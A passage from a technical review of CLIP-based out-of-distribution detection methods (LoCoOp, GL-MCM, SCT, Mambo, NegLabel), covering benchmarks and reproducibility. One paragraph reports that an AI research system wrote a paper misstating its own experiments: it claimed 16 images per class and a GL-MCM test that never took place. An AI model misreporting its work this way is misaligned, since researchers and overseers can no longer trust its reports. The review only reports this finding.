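$$L = L_{\text{CoOp}} - \frac{\lambda}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J} H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_m p(m)\log p(m)$$

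The entropy $H$ is 0 when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\log 1000 \approx 6.91$, when all classes are equally probable.

In an invented example, a photograph of a husky has one patch with an ear and another with grass. For the ear, "husky" ranks 12th, behind other breeds, so LoCoOp leaves the patch out of the background term. For the grass, "husky" ranks 640th, so the patch counts as background. CLIP gives "lawn mower" a probability of 40% for the grass and spreads the other 60% almost evenly over the remaining 999 names. The entropy is then about 4.82, and if this is the only background patch, it contributes $-0.25 \times 4.82 \approx -1.20$ to the loss. If training made all the names equally probable, the contribution would fall to −1.73. A small change to the prompts may be enough to even out the probabilities, because at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01,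 "lawn mower" reaches 40% with a similarity just 0.065 above the others.

### What the background term changes

In this example, the background term mainly weakens the match between grass and "lawn mower". It does not separate grass from "husky", whose probability even rises slightly, from about 0.06% towards 0.1%. This is because LoCoOp counts the grass patch as background only if "husky" ranks outside the top 200 classes for that patch. If "husky" had become similar enough to grass to rank in the top 200, LoCoOp would not correct this error.

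The correction must therefore come from photos of other classes. In a photo of a tractor on a lawn, the grass may match "husky" well and "tractor" badly. The grass patch then counts as background, and evening out its probabilities weakens the link between grass and huskies. This can work because the training set has many classes with similar backgrounds. It would presumably work less well for a class whose background no other class shares.

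The term only makes background regions equally similar to all the class names, as NegPrompt's image term does. Miyai and colleagues write that it makes them dissimilar to every name, which overstates its effect. Equal similarity is enough for a detector that uses the MCM score, because that score depends only on differences between similarities.

The background term is a form of outlier exposure, with outliers taken from ID images. Like Hendrycks and colleagues' method, it aims for equal probability for all classes, but the formulas differ slightly. Apart from constants, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise $D(u\,\|\,p)$ and LoCoOp minimises $D(p\,\|\,u)$, where $p$ is the predicted class distribution, $u$ is the uniform distribution and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Both divergences are zero when the predicted probabilities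 are uniform.

LoCoOp doesn't require anyone to collect outliers or check them for ID classes, and it trains 8,192 parameters instead of a whole network. But its outliers can only be things that appear around the objects in the training photographs, such as grass, sky, walls and people.

### The GL-MCM score

Many ID photographs also contain other things. Most of ImageNet's pictures of stretchers also show people, for example, and the vector of the whole image then partly represents the people. GL-MCM, which Miyai and colleagues developed shortly before LoCoOp, compensates for this by adding the best match found in any single region:

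$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \max_{i,m}\, p_i(m)$$

Both terms of the score use a temperature of 1, so the score in effect adds two gaps between the highest similarity and the average similarity. One gap is for the whole image, and the other is for the region where the gap is largest.

The regional term doesn't work on its own. Miyai and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 73.59% with it, probably because an outlier has 196 regions and needs a chance match in only one of them. Adding it to MCM, however, lowers FPR95 from 42.82% to 35.47% without any training. The gain is largest on iNaturalist, where FPR95 falls from 30.94% to 15.18%. On Textures, FPR95 stays the same and AUROC falls from 86.10% to 83.63%.

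Whether a picture with one ID object among several others should count as ID depends on the application, so the weight of the regional term can be adjusted. Miyai and colleagues recommend a larger weight for crowded pictures. On a test made from MS-COCO, in which every ID image also contained an object outside the ID classes, GL-MCM lowered average FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21%.

GL-MCM suits LoCoOp because LoCoOp trains the prompts to favour no class in background regions. A patch of grass or sky in an outlier image is then less likely to match a class name by chance and raise the score. The measurements only partly support this. Miyai and colleagues write that GL-MCM improves LoCoOp much more than CoOp at every number of training images, which is true for AUROC but not for FPR95. With 16 images per class, switching from MCM to GL-MCM raises LoCoOp's AUROC by 0.8 points and lowers CoOp's by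 0.1, but it reduces FPR95 by 5.3 points for LoCoOp and 6.2 for CoOp. CoOp's FPR95 also improves more than LoCoOp's with one image per class.

### Results on the standard ImageNet test

Without training, GL-MCM has an average AUROC of 90.83% and an average FPR95 of 35.47% over the four outlier sets.

| Images per class | AUROC, CoOp | FPR95, CoOp | AUROC, LoCoOp | FPR95, LoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
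| 1 | 90.25% | 36.58% | 92.14% | 33.52% |
| 2 | 90.14% | 36.91% | 92.46% | 32.30% |
| 4 | 90.98% | 33.82% | 93.01% | 29.61% |
| 8 | 91.47% | 31.80% | 93.27% | 28.20% |
| 16 | 91.82% | 30.67% | 93.52% | 28.66% |

LoCoOp does better than CoOp in every row, and with four images per class it already does better than CoOp with 16. Training LoCoOp on 16 images per class lowers FPR95 by 6.8 points compared with untrained GL-MCM, but CoOp alone lowers it by 4.8. NegLabel later reached an FPR95 of 25.40% with no training images.

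Two other groups repeated the comparison between LoCoOp and CoOp with 16 images. In *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), LoCoOp's FPR95 was 2.9 points lower than CoOp's. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it was only 0.6 points lower, which could easily be chance because LoCoOp's own results varied more than that between runs. LoCoOp's lead in AUROC was more consistent, at 1.9 and 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 in the original paper.

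The effect depends strongly on the type of outlier. This table gives the original paper's FPR95 for each set, again with GL-MCM:

| Outlier set | No training | LoCoOp, 1 image | CoOp, 16 images | LoCoOp, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 15.18% | 24.61% | 14.60% | 16.05% |
| SUN | 30.42% | 25.62% | 28.48% | 23.44% |
| Places | 38.85% | 34.00% | 36.49% | 32.87% |
| Textures | 57.93% | 49.86% | 43.13% | 42.28% |

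With 16 images, LoCoOp's advantage over CoOp comes mostly from SUN and Places. This makes sense because both sets contain scenes, and the background of a photograph is usually part of a scene. ID-like crops help mainly on the other two sets. However, part of LoCoOp's gain on Places may be spurious, because many Places images show ImageNet classes.

On iNaturalist, LoCoOp with one image per class accepts 24.61% of the outliers, while untrained GL-MCM accepts 15.18%. CoOp with one image per class accepts 21.30%, so about two thirds of the increase comes from tuning the prompts on so few images, and the rest comes from the background term. Even with 16 images per class, LoCoOp does slightly worse on this set than untrained CLIP with the same scoring method. A user who expects close-up pictures of unfamiliar plants would therefore do better without the training.

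### Cost, settings and accuracy

Training LoCoOp takes about 1.4 times as long as training CoOp and uses 1.1 times as much memory, even with 100 background regions per image. CoOp did no better after 70 passes through the images than after the usual 50, so the longer training doesn't explain LoCoOp's better results. Scoring an image takes about 6 milliseconds with GL-MCM and 2.6 with MCM. CoCoOp, which adjusts its prompts to each image, takes 149 milliseconds and has a higher FPR95.

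LoCoOp works well with all the cuts tested between 200 and 980, so the exact choice of 200 is not critical. With a cut of 0, every region counts as background, including the object itself, and detection gets worse. With a cut of 1,000, no region counts as background, and the method is the same as CoOp. Even at 980, where only about one region per image counts as background, LoCoOp is clearly better than CoOp. The method therefore doesn't need to find all of the background, as long as most of the regions it selects really are background.

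Miyai and colleagues tried two other rules for choosing regions. Selecting regions where the correct class has a probability below 1/1,000 works equally well, with an FPR95 of 28.65%. Using an entropy threshold gives 36.38%, which is worse than CoOp. They attribute this to the difficulty of choosing the threshold. But according to their description, the rule selects regions with *low* entropy, which CLIP classifies most confidently. Many of these probably show the object, so the poor result isn't surprising.

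With 16 images per class, LoCoOp classifies 71.7% of ID images correctly, compared with 72.1% for CoOp. Miyai and colleagues suggest that LoCoOp loses accuracy because backgrounds can help to identify objects, as green grass may for a dog. The loss is small enough to be chance, and with one image per class LoCoOp is slightly more accurate (66.9% against 66.2%), but the explanation is plausible. Grass is good evidence for a dog if the picture must show either a dog or a teapot, but much weaker evidence if it may show neither, because many other things also stand on grass.

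### When the object counts as background

Yu and colleagues' objection to ID-like crops also applies to LoCoOp. The ranking rule sometimes misclassifies parts of the object as background, so training treats part of a husky, for example, as an outlier.

To test how much this matters, Yu and colleagues split training images into two groups by how certain CLIP was about them. LoCoOp's FPR95 was clearly higher when it was trained on the uncertain group. Wrongly chosen regions are a likely cause, but uncertain images may also be unclear or atypical, which would make them worse training examples anyway.

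Self-calibrated tuning (SCT), the remedy that they also added to ID-like training, keeps LoCoOp's regions but changes the weights of the two parts of the loss. If $p$ is the current probability of the correct class for the whole image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SCT}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{CoOp}} + \lambda\,p\,L_{\text{background}}$$

where $L_{\text{background}}$ is the negative average entropy from LoCoOp. For a husky that CLIP recognises with a probability of 0.9, the background term keeps 90% of its weight and the classification term only 10%. For a husky with a probability of 0.2, the background term keeps 20% and the classification term 80%.

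In Yu and colleagues' experiments with 16 images per class, SCT lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 29.47% to 26.47% and raised AUROC from 93.10% to 93.37%. Changing only one of the two weights lowered FPR95 by at most 0.5 points, so the gain depends on changing both. When ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, which have similar classes, took turns as ID and outlier data, SCT lowered LoCoOp's average FPR95 from 31.30% to 25.05%. That is still much worse than the 11.20% that MCM achieved without training in Cao and colleagues' tests.

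Cai and colleagues' method, Mambo, also changes the choice of regions. It learns an additional prompt for "background", which contains no class name, and measures how similar each region is to it. It reduces this value for regions that resemble the correct class, especially if CLIP recognises the image with confidence. A region counts as background if its value $s_i$ exceeds a threshold that varies from image to image:

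$$s_i > \bar{s} - \alpha\,(2p-1)\,\sigma$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the image's regions, and $\alpha$ is a setting. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the values are roughly normally distributed, about 79% of the regions count as background when $p = 0.9$, and about 27% when $p = 0.2$. This avoids a fixed cut in the ranking, but the number of background regions depends on CLIP's confidence instead of the object's size. A dog that fills the picture is often easy to recognise, so Mambo may classify most of it as background.

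With 16 images per class, Mambo had an FPR95 of 25.31% in Cai and colleagues' experiments, compared with 29.01% for LoCoOp. Some of this gain may come from the detection score, because Mambo replaces GL-MCM with a score that averages several regions and also uses the background prompt. Local-Prompt, a method with negative prompts, does better than Mambo with 16 images in Cai and colleagues' table, at 24.88%, although they describe Mambo as the best in all settings.

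In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system the LoCoOp paper and code to improve on, and it came up with a similar idea. It wrote a paper about learning a prompt for "nuisance" regions, which reported an AUROC of 93.0%, compared with 90.9% for LoCoOp. The human researchers noted that the experiments used only a subset of the data and one image per class instead of the stated 16, and that the GL-MCM test described in the paper never took place.

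Li, Wu and colleagues' FoBoR can be added to any of these methods. It gives more weight to background regions that strongly influence the vector of the whole image, according to CLIP's attention values. Grass that often appears with dogs should then count for more than an unrelated object. FoBoR also selects the three regions of the object that are most easily confused with another class, as a husky's ear might be with a wolf's, and trains the prompts not to favour either class there.

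FoBoR lowers LoCoOp's FPR95 from 30.60% to 28.16% with 16 images per class. The background weights alone achieve 28.07%, so the treatment of confusable regions doesn't improve FPR95, though it raises AUROC slightly. The weights may matter less than intended. Each is the sigmoid of $5pr$, where $r$ is the region's share of the attention. With 100 background regions and $p = 0.9$, a region with an average share has a weight of 0.51, and one with ten times that share has 0.61. Unless a few regions receive most of the attention, FoBoR is close to LoCoOp with a weaker background term. Testing LoCoOp with an equally weak term would show how much the attention values contribute.

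Each of the three groups ran LoCoOp again for comparison, and two of them also ran their predecessors' methods. This table gives average FPR95 on the standard ImageNet test:

| Method | Images per class | Yu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Li, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 1 | 34.94% | 32.27% | 35.45% |
| SCT | 1 | 31.09% | 33.56% | 38.65% |
| Mambo | 1 | – | 30.38% | 35.11% |
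| Mambo with FoBoR | 1 | – | – | 31.48% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 29.47% | 29.01% | 30.60% |
| SCT | 16 | 26.47% | 27.78% | 29.25% |
| Mambo | 16 | – | 25.31% | 27.12% |
| Mambo with FoBoR | 16 | – | – | 26.02% |

With 16 images, the methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gains are smaller when another group measures them. SCT's advantage over LoCoOp falls from 3.0 points to between 1.2 and 1.4. With one image, SCT is better than LoCoOp only in its designers' experiments, and Mambo's lead over LoCoOp falls from 1.9 points to 0.3. Results with one image also vary greatly between runs because they depend on which photograph represents each class. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of SCT's FPR95 on iNaturalist was 11 points.

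## Do the methods hold up on harder tests, and does fine-tuning help?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the standard ImageNet test, which no longer separates them well. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP-based detectors on far outliers similar to those in the standard test (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). All nine had an AUROC between 90.4% and 94.8%, so a small change in settings could reorder them.

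Errors in the test sets also make the methods harder to compare. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports the manual check that found ImageNet classes in most of the sampled Places images. Some Places categories overlap with ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a strong classifier recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker classifier missed the pole and rejected the image, which the test counted as correct. Removing such images from the Places sample lowered FPR95 by 19.6 percentage points for the maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 points for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, so the errors had hidden part of the difference between the two.

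The ID images contain errors too. The outliers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set (1.3% of it) that show something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet labels a Denison barb, a small fish, as "electric ray". FPR95 is measured at the threshold where a detector rejects 5% of the ID images, so about a quarter of the ID images a perfect detector rejected would be ones it was right to reject. These images are very difficult to detect as outliers. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51% without being given the outliers' true names.

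### Sibling classes as outliers

Noda and colleagues built a harder test, ImageNet-X, by dividing ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 ID and 500 outlier classes. They grouped the classes under 558 parent categories from WordNet and split each group in half. For example, Dalmatian is an ID class and Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is an outlier class. Each set has 25,000 images, and both sets come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed by relying on differences between photo collections.

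Some classes are easier than this example. With 558 parents for 1,000 classes, at least 116 parents must have only one class, so those classes have no sibling on the other side. Label errors also matter more here than on the standard test, because an image labelled with the wrong sibling may end up on the wrong side.

Two further tests add covariate shift. ImageNet-FS-X includes newly collected photographs, artificially degraded images, and drawings, toys and other depictions of the same classes. Older tests of this kind shifted only the ID images, but Noda and colleagues shifted both the ID and OOD images, so an unusual style doesn't indicate whether an image is ID.

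Wilds-FS-X uses specialised images. Its iWildCam part has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and 91 animal species are ID. The outliers are 90 other species and pictures with no animal, and the covariate shift comes from cameras in new locations. The FMoW part has satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, half of which are ID, and the covariate shift comes from differences in the year of the image.

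The table gives AUROC for all nine detectors, ordered by their results on ImageNet-X. The hard sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, both meant to resemble ImageNet's classes. CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt used 16 training images per class, and ID-like prompts used one.

| Method | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Far outliers | Hard sets | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 80.95% | 75.14% | 92.73% | 76.91% | 56.33% | 57.62% |
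| CLIPN | 77.08% | 69.81% | 93.76% | 82.51% | 55.89% | 61.60% |
| EOE | 77.07% | 71.76% | 93.11% | 67.85% | 55.45% | 62.71% |
| CoOp | 76.63% | 69.41% | 92.38% | 67.54% | 56.44% | 71.35% |
| GL-MCM | 75.36% | 70.79% | 92.08% | 67.43% | 52.85% | 72.46% |
| MCM | 74.32% | 68.83% | 90.52% | 63.72% | 52.80% | 76.42% |
| LoCoOp | 73.74% | 68.40% | 93.49% | 67.77% | 55.99% | 65.50% |
| NegLabel | 72.15% | 68.50% | 94.83% | 70.44% | 53.73% | 78.74% |
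| ID-like prompts | 67.42% | 62.28% | 90.35% | 60.43% | 51.37% | 60.18% |

No method is best on every test. NegLabel leads on far outliers but falls below MCM on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt leads on ImageNet-X but comes last on the wildlife camera images, 21 points behind NegLabel.

### Why NegLabel falls behind on ImageNet-X

NegLabel's mining tends to discard the names of near outliers, so it is unlikely to keep "Great Pyrenees" when dozens of other dog breeds are ID. EOE, which gets outlier names from a language model, may do better on ImageNet-X because those names can include other breeds.

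Missing names would explain why the negative labels don't help, but not why NegLabel does worse than MCM, which doesn't use any. The cause may be that NegLabel adds up the probabilities of all the ID names. Suppose an ID image of a dalmatian has a similarity of 0.30 to its own name, and an outlier image of a Great Pyrenees has 0.28 to each of eight ID breeds. At NegLabel's temperature of 0.01, the dalmatian's match counts $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as each of the others. The eight weaker matches together outweigh it, so the outlier can score higher than the ID image. MCM at a temperature of 1 depends on how far the best match exceeds the average, and would rank the dalmatian first. Noda and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Running NegLabel on ImageNet-X with only the most probable ID name in the numerator would test it.

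NegLabel did better than MCM on the hard tests in Jiang and colleagues' own paper. With ImageNet-20 as ID and ImageNet-10 as outliers, FPR95 was 4.60% for NegLabel and 13.04% for MCM. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ImageNet-10 as outliers, it was 40.20% for NegLabel and 60.00% for MCM. These results don't contradict those on ImageNet-X, because these tests use much shorter lists of ID names, which give an outlier fewer chances to match many names moderately well, and they don't systematically divide sibling classes between ID and outliers.

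### What CLIPN and NegPrompt may owe to other causes

CLIPN's AUROC of 82.5% on the hard sets is 12 points higher than NegLabel's, but one of those sets, SSB-hard, is flawed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked. A perfect detector would accept those images and could rank them no better than chance against ordinary ID images, so its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about $0.584 + 0.416 \times 0.5 \approx 79\%$. NINCO has no such images, but it is much smaller than SSB-hard and would raise the combined figure only to about 81 or 82%.

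CLIPN is already slightly above this level, so it must give lower scores to many images that do show an ID class than to ordinary ID images. It may do poorly on small or partly hidden objects, or it may respond to differences between the collections of photographs. ImageNet-X removes these differences, and CLIPN is no better than EOE there.

CLIPN and NegPrompt have the two highest scores on the hard sets and on ImageNet-X, but some of their lead may come from the underlying model rather than their negative prompts. Their original papers both used a CLIP trained on LAION-2B, while the other methods normally use OpenAI's. Noda and colleagues don't state which weights they used for each method, so it's unclear whether their experiments kept this difference. Running MCM on both versions of CLIP would show how much the model affects the scores.

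NegPrompt's result on ImageNet-X fits its design. It learns prompts that stay close to the class names but don't match the ID images especially well, and sibling classes should lie in that region. On the wildlife-camera images, CLIP often can't match a species to its name, so the outliers may not lie near the names. Empty landscapes aren't near any species name either. Both explanations are untested.

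LoCoOp does worse on ImageNet-X than GL-MCM, which uses the same score without training (73.7% against 75.4%). LoCoOp's background term trains the prompts not to match background such as grass and sky, which helps little when the outlier is a different breed of dog, also on grass.

### How much does covariate shift matter?

All nine detectors do worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by 5.5 points on average. This probably understates the effect, since about half of the combined images are unchanged from ImageNet-X. The methods rank in much the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

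Noda and colleagues conclude that few-shot methods lose more than zero-shot methods because training biases them towards the style of the training images. The evidence is thin. The average loss is 5.9 points for the four few-shot methods and 5.3 for the five zero-shot ones, and the method that loses most is CLIPN, which uses no ID images. Tuning does seem to hurt in one direct comparison, where CoOp with the MCM score loses 7.2 points and MCM with ordinary prompts loses 5.5.

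NegLabel loses the least, 3.7 points. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, in which they replaced the ID images of the standard test with four unusual versions of ImageNet and kept the same outliers:

| ID images | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, NegLabel | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 90.82% | 94.21% | 43.93% | 25.40% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 87.43% | 93.08% | 55.61% | 29.77% |
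| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 82.26% | 93.59% | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other depictions) | 76.68% | 94.54% | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a ResNet-50) | 72.16% | 87.94% | 80.88% | 43.23% |

MCM loses up to 19 points of AUROC and NegLabel at most 6. NegLabel even does slightly better on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs, perhaps because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.

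Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that MCM has to find the right class, which is harder in a sketch, while NegLabel doesn't because it sums over all the ID names. If so, the sum that helps NegLabel with unusual ID images may also make it accept sibling classes.

The two sets of results differ mainly in their outliers. Jiang and colleagues used plants, scenes and textures as outliers alongside unusual ID images. On ImageNet-FS-X, where the outliers are sibling classes, NegLabel's resistance to covariate shift only lets it roughly match MCM (68.5% against 68.8%).

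### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

NegLabel and MCM do best on the wildlife cameras, and every method that learns prompts does worse than both. Empty pictures may be part of the reason. iWildCam has nearly twice as many outlier images as ID images, though its classes are evenly divided, so some outlier classes must be very large. If "empty" is one of them, much of the task is to tell whether a picture contains an animal. NegLabel has many words for plants and landscapes that could match an empty scene, while EOE's guessed labels are probably mostly other animals, which might also match the ID species. Reporting results separately for empty pictures and unlisted species would test this explanation.

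A simpler explanation for LoCoOp's poor result may be its cutoff and scoring method. With its usual cutoff of 200, LoCoOp finds no background when there are only 91 classes. Noda and colleagues took their settings from earlier studies, and if they kept this cutoff, LoCoOp differed from CoOp only in being scored with GL-MCM instead of MCM. The figures are consistent with this, since switching from MCM to GL-MCM without training lowers AUROC by 4 points, and LoCoOp is 6 points below CoOp.

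On the satellite images, every AUROC is between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing. CLIP correctly classifies only 20% to 23% of images from the 31 ID categories, and CoOp raises this to about 39%. Overhead images are rare in ordinary captioned data, and many types of building look alike from above.

### What tuning on a few images achieves

CoOp and MCM use the same score, so comparing them in Noda and colleagues' table isolates the effect of prompt tuning. Tuning on 16 images per class raises AUROC by 1.9 points on far outliers, 3.8 on the hard sets, 2.3 on ImageNet-X, 0.6 on ImageNet-FS-X and 3.6 on the satellite images. It lowers AUROC by 5.1 points on the wildlife cameras. Tuning therefore usually gives a small improvement, which is smaller than the differences between detection methods.

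Ming and Li came to a more favourable view of fine-tuning, but they tested mostly far outliers. They used the four outlier sets of the standard test with five ID datasets and 16 images per class. These are their results with the MCM score, except that the zero-shot FPR95 for ImageNet-1k is from MCM's original paper:

| ID dataset | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CoOp | FPR95, zero-shot | FPR95, CoOp |
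|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 92.90% | 95.30% | 15.28% | 6.41% |
| Oxford-Pets | 89.10% | 93.40% | 3.02% | 0.77% |
| Food-101 | 86.10% | 85.50% | 3.03% | 2.71% |
| Stanford-Cars | 65.27% | 78.50% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet-1k | 68.77% | 71.63% | 42.74% | 37.74% |

The gain is large on Caltech-101, but there was little room for improvement on the pets, food and cars datasets. On ImageNet-1k, tuning the prompts of the mid-sized CLIP works about as well as using a larger CLIP without tuning, which has an FPR95 of 38.17%.

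The choice of score can matter more than tuning. On Caltech-101, replacing the plain highest similarity with MCM lowered zero-shot FPR95 from 37.96% to 15.28%. After tuning with CoCoOp, which adapts the prompt to each image, the choice of score made little difference, with an FPR95 of 5.94% for the plain similarity and 5.02% for MCM. Ming and Li found that tuning moves ID images a few degrees closer to the nearest class name and outliers slightly further away, which would explain the small difference.

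### Training a whole classifier

With a full set of labelled images, a user can train a classifier instead of tuning prompts. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, compared zero-shot CLIP with two trained alternatives. One is a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, with the image encoder unchanged. The other is an ordinary image classifier, a small ResNet-18. They scored all three by the highest softmax probability. Their own method, COOkeD, averages the three sets of class probabilities. The table gives AUROC:

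| ID images | Outliers | Zero-shot CLIP | Classifier on CLIP vectors | Ordinary classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist | 88.54% | 89.07% | 87.06% | 93.01% |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 75.06% | 76.92% | 77.66% | 82.22% |
| ImageNet-1k with covariate shift | iNaturalist | 81.90% | 74.91% | 76.25% | 83.79% |
| ImageNet-1k with covariate shift | NINCO | 66.17% | 60.40% | 63.91% | 68.12% |
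| Satellite images (PatternNet) | other PatternNet classes | 72.50% | 96.32% | 94.91% | 94.30% |
| Textures | other textures | 59.63% | 80.74% | 71.53% | 77.70% |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the three single classifiers are within 3 points of one another. Training helps a lot with satellite images and textures, where the class names give CLIP less information. Under covariate shift, zero-shot CLIP is the best of the three, presumably because it hasn't adapted to the style of one training set.

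Averaging the classifiers works well because they make different mistakes. The combination is best in every ImageNet row. It falls slightly behind the classifier on CLIP vectors when tested on satellite images and textures, where its zero-shot component is weak. It also requires a complete labelled training set and runs two networks at test time.

The result on PatternNet is far better than the near-chance results on FMoW, so satellite images as such are evidently not the obstacle. The trained classifiers name more than 99% of PatternNet's ID images correctly, which shows that its categories are much easier to tell apart. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also trained on all the labelled images, whereas the prompt-tuning methods on FMoW had at most 16 per class. Training a classifier on CLIP's vectors for all of FMoW would show whether the categories or the training matters more.

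NegLabel is weak on near outliers in this study too. With the same mid-sized CLIP, its AUROC against other satellite classes is 65.85%, compared with 71.85% for MCM. Against other textures it is 55.03%, compared with 61.84%. When the outliers are far from the satellite images or textures, NegLabel is again better, with 98.49% compared with 86.81% for satellite images. On ImageNet-1k, it does better than MCM even on the near outliers in NINCO and SSB-hard.

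An ordinary classifier can also beat NegLabel on ImageNet-1k with a good scoring method. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list results for SCALE, which adjusts a classifier's internal activations before scoring the image. With a ResNet-50, SCALE has an AUROC of 81.36% on near outliers and 96.53% on far ones, compared with 73.15% and 94.65% for NegLabel. Jiang and colleagues had found NegLabel better than eight trained detectors, but those detectors used a fine-tuned CLIP and older scoring methods.

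Whether to train therefore depends on the task. When the images show everyday things and the outliers are quite different kinds of things, zero-shot detection with negative labels comes close to the best trained detectors without further training. For specialised images with plenty of labelled examples, a trained classifier is much better. Tuning prompts on a few images is an option between these two, but it usually helps only a little and sometimes makes detection worse.

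### Better classification without better detection

It would be natural to expect a model that classifies ID images better to reject outliers better too. The wildlife cameras are a clear counterexample. The table gives Noda and colleagues' results for classification accuracy and AUROC:

| Method | Accuracy, same camera locations | Accuracy, new locations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP with MCM | 7.63% | 14.68% | 76.42% |
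| CoOp | 40.79% | 41.44% | 71.35% |
| LoCoOp | 45.43% | 43.10% | 65.50% |
| NegPrompt | 36.24% | 37.45% | 57.62% |

Fine-tuning makes CLIP several times as accurate but worse at detecting outliers. Noda and colleagues suggest that the extra learning makes the model less sensitive to small differences between ID classes and outliers, but they don't test this separately.

To classify a picture, the model has to name the right species among 91, but to accept it, the detector only needs evidence that it shows one of them. A model can therefore confuse nearly all the species with one another and still separate pictures of animals from empty ones. Training on labelled images favours features that distinguish one ID species from another, but an unlisted species may share them.

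Stanford-Cars has the same pattern in a milder form. Zero-shot CLIP gets the car model wrong for about a third of the cars, yet it almost never mistakes a forest or a plant for a car. On Food-101, CoOp slightly lowered accuracy and slightly improved detection. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' experiments with covariate shift, the classifier on CLIP vectors was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP (61.9% versus 59.2%) but had a lower AUROC on both outlier sets. A developer has to measure detection separately from accuracy, with outliers like those expected in use.

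### Why published results are hard to compare

Detectors that share the name CLIP-B/16 can start from different weights. With the highest similarity to any class name as the score, FPR95 on the standard test was 69.08% with OpenAI's weights in MCM's original paper and 52.49% with LAION-2B weights in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The prompts also differed, so the weights may not explain the whole 17-point gap. But that gap is larger than the 12 points between CLIPN and the MCM result that Wang and colleagues copied into their table.

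The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" don't always show how much a user has to supply. LAPT, a method described by Miyai and colleagues, needs only the class names from the user and finds or generates its own training images. They classify LAPT as few-shot because it trains on images of the ID classes, although the user supplies no more than for a zero-shot detector.

**Settings chosen on the test outliers.** Jiang and colleagues chose NegLabel's template and other settings on the same four outlier sets used for the final results, which a user who doesn't know the outliers can't do. Their template, "The nice" before each label, beats the bare label only because of Textures. Averaged over the other three sets, FPR95 is 19.3% with "The nice" and 18.0% with the bare label. Without Textures, Jiang and colleagues would probably have chosen a different template.

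Noda and colleagues report an AUROC of 63.72% for MCM on NINCO and SSB-hard, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report 68.90% on near outliers from the same two datasets. This difference is larger than most of the gains from prompt tuning. Much of it may arise because Noda and colleagues pooled the datasets into one set, which gives the larger SSB-hard more weight.

**Copied and unreproduced results.** Jiang and colleagues report CLIPN's results in two tables, with the figures for Places and Textures swapped in one of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took their results for ordinary classifiers from a public leaderboard. One of these detectors, CombOOD, has an AUROC of 95.22% on near outliers and 90.24% on far ones, while every other method on ImageNet-1k does better on far outliers. The team couldn't check this result because they had trouble running the code. They also tried to include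 CLIPN but couldn't reproduce its published results.

Researchers could avoid choosing settings on the test outliers by treating half of the ID classes as outliers, choosing the template and other settings on that split, and then running the real test once. They could follow ImageNet-X to make the split difficult. This approach needs no images beyond those of the ID classes, but the settings would be suited to near outliers, so someone who expects outliers such as plants or textures would also need a few unrelated images.

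## Does broad pretraining remove the need for curated outliers?

Hendrycks and colleagues' outlier exposure needed a collection of unrelated images because their classifiers had trained only on their own classes and had no information about anything else. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which presumably include ferns, forests and woven cloth, together with the words for them, so a user may only have to name things that the model can already match. If so, most users no longer need to collect outliers. MCM does not need outlier names, and NegLabel takes them from a dictionary.

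The opposing view is that pretraining spares the user the work of curation but leaves them dependent on choices other people made without the user's task in mind. Those choices include the sources of the 400 million images and the words in the dictionary. NegLabel's nearly perfect result on plants, for example, depends on the many plant names in WordNet. If CLIP rejects ferns because its training data included many captioned ferns, then pretraining was itself a kind of outlier exposure, on a scale that nobody could check by hand.

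Both sides can agree that a detector needs information about things outside its classes. They disagree about whether outlier images chosen for the task still add anything, and what happens when the pretraining data didn't cover the outliers.

### "A photo of something"

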